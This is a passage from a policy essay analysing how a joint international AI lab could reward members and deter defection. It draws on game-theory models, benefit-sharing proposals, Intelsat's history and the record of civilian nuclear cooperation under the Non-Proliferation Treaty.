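Deals can also fail because a state expects to lose its chance to build. In a 2016 talk on his research, Spaniel explained that the rival would like to promise permanent concessions but would stop making them once the state could no longer build. The state foresees this and builds while it can. A joint lab could create the same problem. As it drew further ahead and hired researchers from its member countries, those countries would become less able to start their own programmes, and the lab would have less reason to keep making concessions to them. A cautious government might refuse to join unless it received something the founders could not easily take back, such as equity with voting rights.

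Spaniel finds that if the rival does not know how capable a state is, or what work it has already done, the rival's best offer may leave some risk that the state will build. A larger offer would remove that risk but would give more than necessary to states that were willing to accept less.

According to a Carnegie Endowment (2018) study of nuclear bargaining, as a state gets closer to a bomb, its threat to build one becomes more serious but its promise not to becomes harder to believe, and the best time to bargain is when the state first becomes able to produce material for a bomb. If the same is true of AI, promises would be easier to believe under the MIRI draft, which would stop development far below superintelligence, than under Plan A, which would leave both superpowers at the frontier.

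### Who provides the benefits and penalties

Somebody has to provide the benefits of membership and punish cheats. Coe and Vaynman (2015) ask who did this for the NPT. Some scholars see the treaty as a grand bargain, which most states accept because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers. Others see it as a cartel of nuclear powers that keeps everyone else out. Coe and Vaynman combine the two views in a formal model. In it, a minority of states would build the bomb whatever others did, so the United States and the Soviet Union had to work together to coerce them. They could do so only because most states complied willingly.

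On this theory, the great powers did not have to reward every state for complying. Willing states also had reason to expect that the treaty would not leave them at a disadvantage, since the superpowers would stop their neighbours from getting the bomb. This protection is a benefit of membership, and some governments might value it more than anything a joint lab could produce.

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on data about how the superpowers responded to states that did not join or comply, and found support for it. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the political scientist Julia Macdonald calls the argument convincing, but asks whether it still holds without two superpowers to share the burden, and whether China would cooperate with the United States as the Soviet Union did. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers began to cooperate because new nuclear weapons had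 made their own allies harder to control. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees in part, and gives more weight to the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States, which gave both countries a reason to stabilise the Cold War.

For AI, the theory suggests that the United States and China could together prevent most other countries from defecting. It is much less useful for explaining how to keep those two from defecting themselves. The superpowers kept their nuclear weapons while stopping others from getting any, whereas the MIRI draft would also forbid the United States and China to build superintelligence. Those two countries would be the most able to cheat, and no stronger power could coerce them.

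Coe and Vaynman returned to the problem of cheating in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). Their model resembles the formula above, but it runs over many rounds and includes the cost of arming. In each round, a cheat loses its reward if the other side detects its programme or if the programme succeeds and reveals itself. With a 30% chance of detection and a 10% chance of success, the chance of losing the reward in a given round is again 37%.

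This model also limits the reward. The side offering it will give no more than the agreement saves it in weapons and war, because otherwise it would do better without the agreement. The founders of a joint lab would therefore offer benefits worth 181 only if they expected to lose at least that much without the agreement. Their expected losses could be that large if they think a secret programme would end in war or in their own defeat, but voters may find it hard to accept giving such benefits to a rival.

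Better monitoring could replace some of the reward for membership. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspectors could be accurate without revealing military secrets, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Inspections need to be more accurate when a successful cheat would gain more. In their example, a limit of 100 nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less when both sides already have many. A strong joint lab might similarly reduce the need for accurate inspections, since a small secret programme would probably remain behind it.

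### Whether the United States and China would both want a deal

For the two leading powers, the main benefit of an agreement might be preventing a dangerous race. In *Part III* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine whether such an agreement would last. These guarantees are secure processors, attached to AI chips, that could prove how the owner used the chips or block forbidden uses.

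In one model, each of two powers values the agreement at 1. If one defects, the race resumes. The winner gets V and the loser gets zero, but the race has a chance c of ending in a catastrophe, such as a major war or loss of control of the AI, in which case both get zero. If the first to defect has a chance w of winning the race, defecting is worth V(1 − c)w, and the agreement is stable as long as this is less than 1.

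Aarne and Petrie suggest that V might be 1.5 and c at least 10%. They base the figure for c partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. With these values, neither side should defect unless it thinks it has more than a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think good verification could keep a defector's chance below that, because the other side would discover the breach quickly and resume its own work.

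The threshold depends heavily on V, the value of winning relative to the agreement. It falls from 74% to 56% if winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, and to 11% if winning is worth ten times as much. Aarne and Petrie think V would be close to 1 for a state that mainly wants to keep what it has, but between 2 and 10 for a state that values extra territory and resources as much as those it already has. Their choice of 1.5 therefore assumes that both governments are fairly satisfied with their position in the world.

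A greater danger of catastrophe, c, makes the agreement more stable. If c is higher than 1 − 1/V, which is 33% when V is 1.5, even a state certain to win should not defect. Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/V, which does not follow from their condition. They admit that their model treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction. For a government that preferred defeat to extinction, racing would be somewhat more attractive than it is in the model.

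Aarne and Petrie also compare two ways of using the hardware. If the chips only report what they are doing, a state can easily break the rules, but its rival can respond just as easily. If the chips block forbidden work, cheating is harder, but a state that secretly got around the block could get far ahead while its rival's chips remained locked. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect an agreement based on reporting to be more stable in most cases, unless a few hours of cheating were enough to win, which they consider implausible at present.

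It may be harder to persuade the leading power to join than to keep it from leaving. Aarne and Petrie write that a state with an 80% chance of winning the race might still join, given plausible values. With their example values, however, racing would be worth 1.08 to that state, so it would refuse. It would join only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17%, or if the weaker side offered enough concessions.

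Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Katzke and Futerman reached a similar conclusion from the assumption that a race would endanger everyone in it. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the conclusion holds only if neither government values victory too highly or feels too sure of winning, and each believes that the other sees the matter the same way.

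*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* gives some reason to doubt the claim in Plan A that China would accept strict controls because it would otherwise fall hopelessly behind. The essay puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies. The American lead might shrink, or it might not bring dominance. Even if it would, Chinese leaders might not believe it in time. They would then have little reason to accept what the essay considers one of the most invasive agreements in history.

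According to the essay, the threat to each country's compute could also make signing look riskier than refusing, because leaders would be accepting a definite danger from a rival to avoid an uncertain one from AI. The country whose economy depended less on AI would lose less if both sides' compute were destroyed, so it might use the threat in unrelated disputes. Experts might also wrongly conclude that a country had cheated.

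The formula ignores such mistakes by treating B as certain for any member that complies. With a 10% chance of wrongful punishment, complying in the worked example would be worth 8 instead of 10. In Coe and Vaynman's 2019 model, too, monitoring may miss a violation but never reports one that did not happen. This assumption is probably too optimistic for AI.

One of Plan A's authors accepted that the case for China's participation would be much weaker if China caught up, or failed to realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. He added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because whichever country is behind has more to gain from one. This fits Aarne and Petrie's model, in which a clear favourite has the strongest reason to refuse a deal. The two governments might therefore find it easiest to agree when neither is confident of winning, provided that both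 fear the consequences of a race.

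## What members of a joint lab would receive, and whether it can be withheld

A joint lab could offer its members many benefits, including access to weaker models, new medicines, revenue and protection, without giving them control over its strongest systems. These benefits discourage cheating only if a state would lose them by cheating, and some are much easier to take away than others. But the easier a benefit is to take away, the less a cautious government can rely on it when deciding whether to join.

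### MacAskill's terms of good standing

William MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought sets out the benefits in unusual detail. A country that did not join could still be in good standing if it had verifiably not tried to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission, and had not launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. It could then buy cheap API access to whichever models the project chose to open up, sending requests to a model while the weights stayed on the owner's computers. It could also trade in AI-related and AI-generated products, and would receive a share of the project's profits and of any resources that AI made newly valuable. The project would promise not to use AI to violate the country's sovereignty. A country not in good standing would get none of this, and the others would exclude it from all AI-related trade.

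Full members would also get votes, a share of profits in proportion to their investment, and the right to buy frontier chips (H100s or better). MacAskill wants countries outside the project to benefit too, so that they have less reason to steal model weights, spy or race.

Ten per cent of the equity would go to countries in good standing, half of it in equal shares and half according to population. Suppose the project paid out $1 trillion in profits in one year and all of the roughly 190 countries were in good standing. A country of one million people would receive about $269 million, or $269 a person. China would receive about $8.8 billion, or $6 a person, which is less than 0.05% of its annual economic output, though it could buy more equity. The reserved equity would give the most per person to small states that are very unlikely to build superintelligence. Verdier's analysis of the Non-Proliferation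 Treaty supported the opposite approach, with extra rewards for states that are harder to satisfy.

The United States would have a veto over whether a country is in good standing, because that would be a major decision. MacAskill's draft leaves open whether a country keeps its standing if the vote is deadlocked. The United States could protect a friendly state that had cheated if standing is kept by default, or exclude a country that had followed the rules if it is lost by default.

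### Which benefits the lab could take away

The table compares the main benefits. Its entries are judgements about how each benefit works, since no joint lab exists to test them.

| Benefit | Can members keep it from outsiders? | Can they cut it off after a breach? | Does it keep coming? | Would it help a secret programme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted model access | Yes, while free models are weaker | Yes, within hours | Yes | Somewhat, with coding and research |
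| Scientific and medical results | Medicines yes, published findings no | Only future supplies and results | Yes, if discoveries continue | Very little |
| Equity and revenue | Yes | Yes, unless the law protects the owner | Yes | Yes, as money |
| Trade in AI products | Only if most countries enforce the ban | Yes, at a cost to the sellers | Yes | Depends on the product |
| Chips | Largely | Only future deliveries | Yes, as old chips need replacing | Yes, directly |
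| Safety research | With difficulty | Only future results | Yes, if research continues | Yes, by making it less risky |
| Promises not to use AI against a member | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Model access is the easiest benefit to withdraw, because the lab only has to stop answering a country's requests. The lab could also limit what members do with its models, for instance by making the models refuse to help with AI research. Some of the models' capabilities would still be likely to leak. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) mentions that companies may restrict API access to prevent customers from imitating their models, which a customer can do by training a new model on the original's answers. A member could do the same to help a secret programme.

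The strongest models might be too dangerous to offer even to loyal members. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks, as Andrea Miotti recounts in Persuasion. If a joint lab did the same, loyal members would receive weaker models and would have less to lose by breaking away.

Medicines are a mixed case because the lab could stop supplying a drug but could not stop a country's chemists from using a formula it had already published. Patents would offer little protection against a government that had decided to break the rules. Members might also be reluctant to punish a government by denying treatment to its sick.

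A ban on trade in AI products would need many countries to enforce it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a certification scheme in which a state could obtain a certificate only if it restricted trade in AI products with uncertified states. This would give each certified state a reason to help enforce the ban. The ban's scope would be hard to define, though, once companies used AI to design or make most goods. A broad definition would make it close to a general embargo, which would also hurt the countries imposing it.

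Chips are harder to take back, because a supplier can refuse the next order but chips already delivered keep working for years. A secret programme also needs them more than anything else in the table. The United States has already tried to sort buyers by how far it trusts them. In May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment described a rule that put almost no restrictions on a few close allies, kept existing bans on countries such as China and Russia, and placed most others in a middle group. The Trump administration was planning to replace the rule before it came into force, so the conditions for being a trusted buyer can change when the US government changes.

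A lab would keep more control by offering members computing time in supervised data centres, because it could end their access at once. It might instead offer finished products. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) advised the US government to support access to useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for frontier compute of their own. If that worked, membership would make states both less able and less inclined to defect.

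Safety research is the benefit a lab would least want to withhold, because everybody is safer if a breakaway programme keeps control of its system. But sharing it could also encourage such programmes. Katzke and Futerman argue that fear of losing control is one of the main reasons for restraint, and a government that had learned the lab's methods would have less to fear.

A government that feared the lab might value a promise not to use AI against members more than all the other benefits of joining. The promise would also not help a secret programme. But the lab's most powerful members could break the promise once nobody could resist them. Withdrawing it from a member suspected of cheating would also amount to a threat, which might lead that member to work faster.

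### Other plans for sharing the benefits

Researchers often present benefit sharing as a way to attract states that are behind in AI. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that it could also appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market. If so, leading states would have a commercial reason to keep their promises, but they would also be slower to cut off a good customer they suspected of cheating.

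In *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), the providers would be the United States and its democratic allies, which would use their lead in AI to advance global security and prosperity. O'Keefe models this on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which the United States used its nuclear lead to promote peaceful uses and reduce the danger of war. Including the allies would make it much easier to withhold chips. Miotti points out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and that only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print them. A coalition that controlled these companies' exports could supply or withhold chips and machines that no outsider could quickly replace.

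*International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would pool money from member states and development programmes, obtain or build AI systems, and adapt them with local partners for people whom companies serve badly. More speculatively, the Collaborative could give countries a legitimate way to use powerful AI and so reduce instability among competing states. Such access would do most to satisfy governments that want a secret programme because they fear exclusion, but little to satisfy one that wanted superintelligence for itself.

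In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies, rather than a new laboratory, develop AGI under government regulation and that people and governments around the world buy their shares. Even a strategic rival could own part of a company, perhaps up to 20%. Different shares could carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes, and the company might sell those with more votes only to citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI. Voting power would then be partly a reward for membership, while anyone could share in the profits.

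Bostrom hopes that rivals with a stake in the first AGI would be less willing to join a risky race. He relies on property rights because they may prove more robust than rules that governments invent specially for AGI. The host government would promise not to nationalise the AGI company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Many powerful people would own shares, which would give them personal reasons to oppose a seizure.

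The same protections would make it harder to punish a member that cheated. A state that owned 20% of the company and ran a secret programme would keep receiving dividends unless the agreement let the other members freeze them. The state's shares might lose their value if its programme overtook the company, but a government that expected to have superintelligence would probably not mind.

### How Intelsat's members came to build rival systems

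Intelsat, the satellite consortium on which MacAskill modelled his plan, offered its members substantial benefits, but many of them eventually built separate systems. Its membership grew from 14 in 1964 to 68 in 1969 (Schwartz 1986, *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?*). By then its satellites covered the world, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

In exchange for their capital and fees, Intelsat's members received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the system's inventions and technical data, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Their companies could also win contracts if their price and quality were competitive. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%, but fourteen kinds of important decision also needed support from other members holding 12.5% of the votes.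 The permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and tied each member's investment to its use of the system.

At first, Intelsat's members had no good alternative to it. Forethought reports that European governments considered threatening to build a rival system in the early 1960s, but realised that their technology was not good enough and negotiated the best terms they could. Intelsat then kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade. The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small.

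Some members nevertheless wanted systems of their own. During the negotiations for the permanent agreement, the United States asked members to promise that they would use only Intelsat for international public services. Schwartz explains that a group led by France refused because they thought Intelsat awarded too few contracts outside the United States and feared that a monopoly would weaken their sovereignty over communications. France and West Germany also developed their own satellite, Symphonie, partly for benefits that access to Intelsat's satellites could not give them. In *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program*, the CIA attributed the project to technological, economic, political and prestige motives, including a strong desire to improve Europe's position in aerospace.

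Going alone had also become cheaper. Engineers had thought a worldwide system might need 20 to 50 satellites in low orbits, which many countries would have to finance and coordinate. In 1965 Intelsat's first satellite showed that geosynchronous satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator, would work, and three of them could cover the world. Schwartz suggests that a single system may then have been more an economic necessity than a technical one. If better algorithms keep lowering the cost of training AI, the argument for sharing one laboratory could weaken in the same way.

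Intelsat's rules did little to stop members from setting up separate systems. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), a member that wanted a separate system for international public services had to consult the others, who would consider whether it would cause "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. But the assembly of members could only make recommendations, and the agreement exempted systems that served only national security. The assembly could expel a member for breaching its obligations, but it was far from clear that ignoring a recommendation counted as a breach. According to Schwartz, Intelsat's director general, Richard Colino, argued that members might have a wider duty not to defeat the organisation's purpose.

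By 1986 members had taken six separate international systems through this procedure, and each time Intelsat concluded that it would suffer no significant harm. Twenty-two countries proposed a European system, the Arab League's members proposed another, and the United States had one for ships. Algeria, an Intelsat member, even obtained approval to use Intersputnik.

American exceptions made the rule harder to defend. The Europeans pressed harder for regional systems after the United States proposed separate satellites for domestic use. A US government memorandum in the National Archives warned that if the Europeans thought Washington would launch a Canadian satellite wholly independent of Intelsat, Washington would have no way to refuse to help them launch their own. In 1984 President Reagan decided that the national interest required international satellite systems separate from Intelsat.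 An American regulatory document published by Japan's space agency, JAXA, records that his administration wanted to keep these systems off the public telephone networks to protect Intelsat, but recognised that no such restriction could be "air-tight".

Intelsat's equal treatment of members also became a problem. Charging every member the same price for the same type of service helped poorer countries but left heavy users wanting cheaper and more specialised systems. When competition forced Intelsat to lower prices in rich countries, it had to lower them everywhere. Rich countries lost interest in supporting it, and it became a private company in 2001. A joint lab that charged its most capable members to subsidise the others might first lose the members it most needs to keep.

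Intelsat is only a partial guide, because a rival superintelligence could leave a joint lab powerless, a much greater threat than losing some customers to another satellite system. The lab's founders would therefore have much stronger reasons to forbid competition. But copying Intelsat's free exchange of technical data would make this harder, because it would teach members to build advanced AI. An exemption for national security would be even worse, because it would permit the programmes that the system most needed to prevent.

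### Models that anyone can download

A joint lab would have to compete with free models. Some companies publish their models' weights, and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are published. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months.

If that gap persisted, a state expelled from the lab could wait a few months and then download much of what it had lost. In the defection formula, model access would add to the value of membership only to the extent that the lab's models were better than the free ones. A secret programme could also start from the free models.

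The gap would probably grow once a joint lab existed. The lab would train on a larger scale than anyone else, and MacAskill's treaty would restrict large training runs outside the lab and the release of the lab's own weights. Companies in non-member countries could still publish their models, but they would struggle to buy new chips. Developers could keep using better algorithms to improve models below the treaty's compute threshold, although the lab could lower the threshold in response.

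Even a short delay could matter if AI began to speed up its own development. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a decade of progress in a year. At that rate, a state four months behind would lack advances that would take more than three years at today's pace. A state relying on free weights would also need its own chips to run them, and would receive no revenue or promises of protection. Still, model access would be least valuable as a reward in the lab's first years, when it would be trying to attract members but would not yet have pulled ahead.

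### Access that a host government can revoke

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complied but disagreed with the order, because a demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

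Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The Commerce Department later lifted the restrictions. Customers regained Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), and a group of American organisations had regained Mythos 5 earlier under a separate approval. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict foreigners' access to frontier models in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

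The order showed that a government can cut off model access very quickly, which is useful for punishing a cheat. But it affected people in allied countries who had broken no rules, and it could not even separate foreigners from Americans. A lab that wanted to exclude only one country would need to know who its users were, and some users in that country would probably reach its models through companies elsewhere.

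A government considering a joint lab might worry that its hospitals and businesses would depend on a service that Washington could switch off. It might want its own model as insurance, much as France wanted its own satellites. Bostrom acknowledges that a host government might restrict the sale of AI products abroad for military reasons. The risk of losing access could therefore deter a state from cheating once it had joined, but also give it a reason not to join.

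A defender of a joint lab could point out that the interruption lasted less than three weeks, and that no treaty had promised foreign customers access to Anthropic's models. MacAskill's treaty would require a two-thirds vote on deployment decisions, so the United States could not lawfully withdraw a model alone. American law might still restrict members' access, because the lab's contractor could well be an American company. Forethought notes that US arms-export rules similarly made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from military satellite systems.

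Founders other than the United States would need some physical control to secure their rights. MacAskill would place half of the project's compute outside the United States and let any six of the nine founders unlock the divided weights. The eight other founders could therefore keep a model running without American consent, unless the United States could use the shared kill switches to shut down their data centres. Non-founding countries in good standing would not have this safeguard.

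## What nuclear history shows about trading civilian benefits for restraint

Since the 1950s, governments have offered one another civilian nuclear technology in return for promises not to build nuclear weapons. A joint lab would offer a similar exchange, with restricted models and medicines instead of reactors and fuel. The nuclear bargain has lasted long enough for political scientists to test it, but they disagree about the results, because a state can also learn how to build a bomb from the help it receives as a reward for restraint.

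### From Atoms for Peace to Article IV

President Eisenhower proposed trading civilian benefits for restraint in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and in 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Robert Brown's *Controlling the "Absolute Weapon"* describes the agency's purpose as improving security by reducing states' incentive to seek weapons. The agency helps its members with peaceful projects and applies safeguards, which are inspections and accounts that check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material from civilian plants. Hymans (2011) traces the idea of this trade from Eisenhower's speech to the agency's statute and then to Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

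The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear powers only the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards. In return, Article IV confirms their right to civilian nuclear energy and commits members that have the technology to share equipment, materials and knowledge. The nuclear powers also promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

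But civilian and military work overlap. A running reactor produces plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the spent fuel. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. The political scientist Nicholas Miller points out in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that Article IV can cover enrichment and reprocessing, so a state may build the plants that make bomb material and claim to be making fuel.

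Suppliers have since tightened their terms. In 1978 the United States stopped nuclear exports to countries that did not accept safeguards on all their facilities, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an organisation of exporting states, did the same in 1992. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* describes stricter American agreements that required the United Arab Emirates, in 2009, and later Taiwan to give up making nuclear fuel altogether. Miller thinks Washington should not insist on this condition, because buyers can turn to Russia instead and the United States then loses its influence over them. A joint lab would have to draw a similar line between the products of AI and the knowledge needed to train it, and it too could lose members to a less demanding supplier.

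### Whether civilian help leads to weapons programmes

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) concluded that civilian nuclear cooperation makes states more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. The study covered more than 2,000 bilateral agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. The link held even for help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor, so Fuhrmann argued that no assistance is "proliferation-proof". One explanation is that civilian help makes a later weapons programme cheaper, so a government that would never have started one from nothing may do so when it feels threatened.

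*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, reaches a similar conclusion about the IAEA's own aid. According to Miller, the paper links technical aid on the fuel cycle, which includes making and reprocessing reactor fuel, to a higher probability of proliferation. If this is right, the IAEA has made weapons easier to build, even though governments created it to reduce demand for them.

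In his 2017 study, Miller looked at power reactors instead of agreements or aid. He compared countries that had a reactor running or under construction with countries that had neither. He used Christopher Way's list of weapons programmes, and Way and Weeks used an updated version of it in their work on dictators.

| Outcome | Without an energy programme | With an energy programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, 1954–2000 | 0.20% | 0.51% |
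| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb, since 1954 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| US assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 51.5% | 14.8% |
| US assessments that overestimated a weapons programme | 15.2% | 48.1% |
| Years of pursuing weapons in which the US imposed sanctions, 1945–2000 | 8.9% | 29% |

The higher figure in the first row, which seems to support Fuhrmann, represents only four weapons programme starts and depends on counting unfinished reactors. Countries with a working reactor had a 0.17% annual chance of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.25% for the rest. Rich industrial countries are also better able to build both reactors and bombs. When Miller controlled for income and industrial capacity, an energy programme raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by about 40%, while industrial capacity multiplied them by more than seven.

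Miller ran nine such models, with three measures of energy programmes and different sets of controls. Seven estimates were negative, and none of the nine was statistically significant. With only about 15 starts in the data, such tests could easily miss a real effect, as Miller acknowledges. His results count against a strong link between reactors and weapons but cannot rule out a moderate one.

The second row is just as fragile. Miller counts North Korea as a country without an energy programme because its foreign-built power reactor was never finished. If he had counted it as having one, half of the weapons programmes in countries with nuclear energy would have produced a bomb, compared with two out of seven elsewhere.

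Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they measured different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, five of the seven countries that Miller lists as pursuing weapons without an energy programme. These countries may have gained some knowledge from cooperation without depending on imported reactors and fuel. Miller similarly suggests that ending a cooperation agreement does a country little harm, but that severely disrupting its electricity supply could seriously damage its economy.

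If so, a joint lab should avoid small benefits that are mainly know-how. Hymans disagrees with Fuhrmann more fundamentally, arguing that civilian cooperation may often seriously hamper the growth of a developing country's capacity to build weapons.

### Why reactors might restrain their owners

According to Miller, a civilian nuclear programme makes a country easier for foreign intelligence agencies to watch, because the programme's buildings and scientists are known, it regularly buys equipment abroad, and it usually has to admit inspectors. This would explain why American analysts were much less likely to underestimate weapons programmes in countries with nuclear energy.

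They were not much more accurate, though. The figures in the table imply that they were right about 37% of the time for countries with energy programmes and 33% for the others. They mostly replaced missed warnings with false alarms. The sample is also small, with 60 assessments of 15 countries, and includes only assessments that the US government has declassified. Under an AI agreement, visible civilian work might help other states notice a breakaway programme, but it might also lead them to punish a member that was complying.

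The other restraint is dependence on imported fuel, which a country could lose if it broke the rules. Most power reactors use ordinary water and enriched uranium. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only twelve countries made fuel rods for these reactors.

Sweden became dependent in this way without meaning to. In the late 1940s its government planned an energy programme that would also produce plutonium for bombs. By the early 1960s its reactors used heavy water from the United States, and using them for military work would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. Swedish officials also found that reactors using enriched uranium would be cheaper, but these would need American fuel and bring American inspections. The United States kept the price of that fuel low partly to encourage such choices. Sweden eventually abandoned its weapons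 plans, partly because it depended on American technology.

Civilian programmes can also create domestic opponents of a bomb. Japan's nuclear industry relied on imported uranium and foreign trade, and after North Korea's 2006 test, industry officials opposed even discussing nuclear weapons. But Japan also had an American security guarantee and a public that disliked nuclear weapons, so nobody can tell how much its industry mattered. Companies that built their business on a joint lab's AI models might likewise lobby against a secret programme.

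These restraints did not stop France, South Africa, India or Pakistan, all of which acquired the bomb while they had energy programmes. The United States never threatened France with sanctions. It imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan, but waived them when other foreign-policy aims seemed more important. South African leaders saw little reason to give up the bomb because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway.

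### States that never appear in the data

All these comparisons face a selection problem, because governments do not receive nuclear help at random. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek reactors and training abroad. Suppose that 10 of 100 states want the bomb, and that half of those will start a weapons programme with or without civilian help. Suppose also that 80% of the states that want it obtain civilian help, compared with 20% of the others. Then 4 of the 26 states that received help would start a programme, compared with 1 of the 74 that did not. Recipients would be about eleven times as likely to start one, even though the help had no effect.

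Suppliers could prevent this by refusing to help suspicious customers, but they seem not to have done so consistently. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann found very little evidence that concern about the spread of weapons explained which countries received civilian nuclear help.

The bias in Miller's data might also run the other way. Governments that invest in nuclear energy may want weapons less to begin with, or suppliers may refuse reactors to the most dangerous countries. Miller found only one country, Libya, that foreign pressure kept from starting a power reactor, and it already had a weapons programme. He controlled for rivalries, recent military disputes and nuclear-armed allies, but he could not measure how much each government wanted the bomb.

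Selection also hides the effect of threatening sanctions. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that American sanctions have mostly failed to stop weapons programmes already under way, but have deterred other states from starting them. He dates this effect from the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible by writing it into law. States that expect and fear sanctions do not start programmes, so the programmes that do start are mostly ones that sanctions will not stop.

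The record of sanctions could be misleading. Suppose that 100 governments want a bomb and the threat of sanctions deters 80 of them. The other 20 start programmes and face sanctions, and two give up. A researcher who looked only at cases where sanctions were imposed would find a success rate of 10%, although the policy had stopped 82 of the 100 governments.

Sanctions can still stop an existing nuclear programme. Miller, in his MIT thesis *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, uses case studies of Pakistan and Taiwan to argue that they do so only if the state depends on the United States and underestimated the likelihood of sanctions when it started the programme.

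Several reviewers of Miller's later book accepted its main argument in a 2019 roundtable, *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable XI-9*. Fuhrmann wrote that the argument implied there would be far more than nine nuclear powers today without American policy. But Julia Macdonald pointed out that suppliers restricted nuclear exports in the same years, which makes it hard to say how much the sanctions achieved. Andrew Coe, whose work with Vaynman stresses cooperation between the superpowers, objected that Miller had neglected the Soviet Union. He argued that if Washington had let its friends have the bomb, Moscow would have let its friends have it too.

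The same uncertainty would affect a joint lab. If few members cheated, its founders could not easily tell whether the benefits or the penalties had deterred the others, or whether the others had never wanted superintelligence.

### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan are the clearest cases in which dependence made threats effective. Both faced dangerous neighbours and had started weapons programmes before they began building nuclear power stations with American help in the 1970s.

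Taiwan imported more than 80% of its energy, mostly as oil, and the government saw nuclear power as the way to reduce that dependence. In 1977 officials met to discuss American demands about their nuclear work. According to a study that Miller quotes, most of them said Taiwan had to accept, because nuclear plants would soon supply half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea made similar plans for nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis. Canada added to the American pressure by threatening to withhold power reactors unless South Korea gave up a planned reprocessing plant. Both governments abandoned their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

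The United States also threatened to withdraw military protection and aid, and Miller thinks this mattered a great deal. These cases show that threats can succeed against a country that depends on one patron for its fuel, money and defence, but they cannot show whether losing nuclear fuel alone would have been enough.

Dependence did not remove Taiwan's motive either. Taiwan resumed secret nuclear work in the 1980s, and the United States had to force it to stop again in 1988. A joint lab might also have to keep watching members that had already yielded to pressure once.

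### North Korea and the Agreed Framework

North Korea took the benefits of an agreement while it worked on another way to make nuclear weapons. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992. The agency concluded that North Korea had probably made enough plutonium for one or two weapons by then.

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme. The United States agreed to arrange the construction of two light-water reactors, which are less convenient for making bomb material, and to supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The two governments also planned to move towards normal relations. Inspectors confirmed for eight years that the plutonium plants remained frozen.

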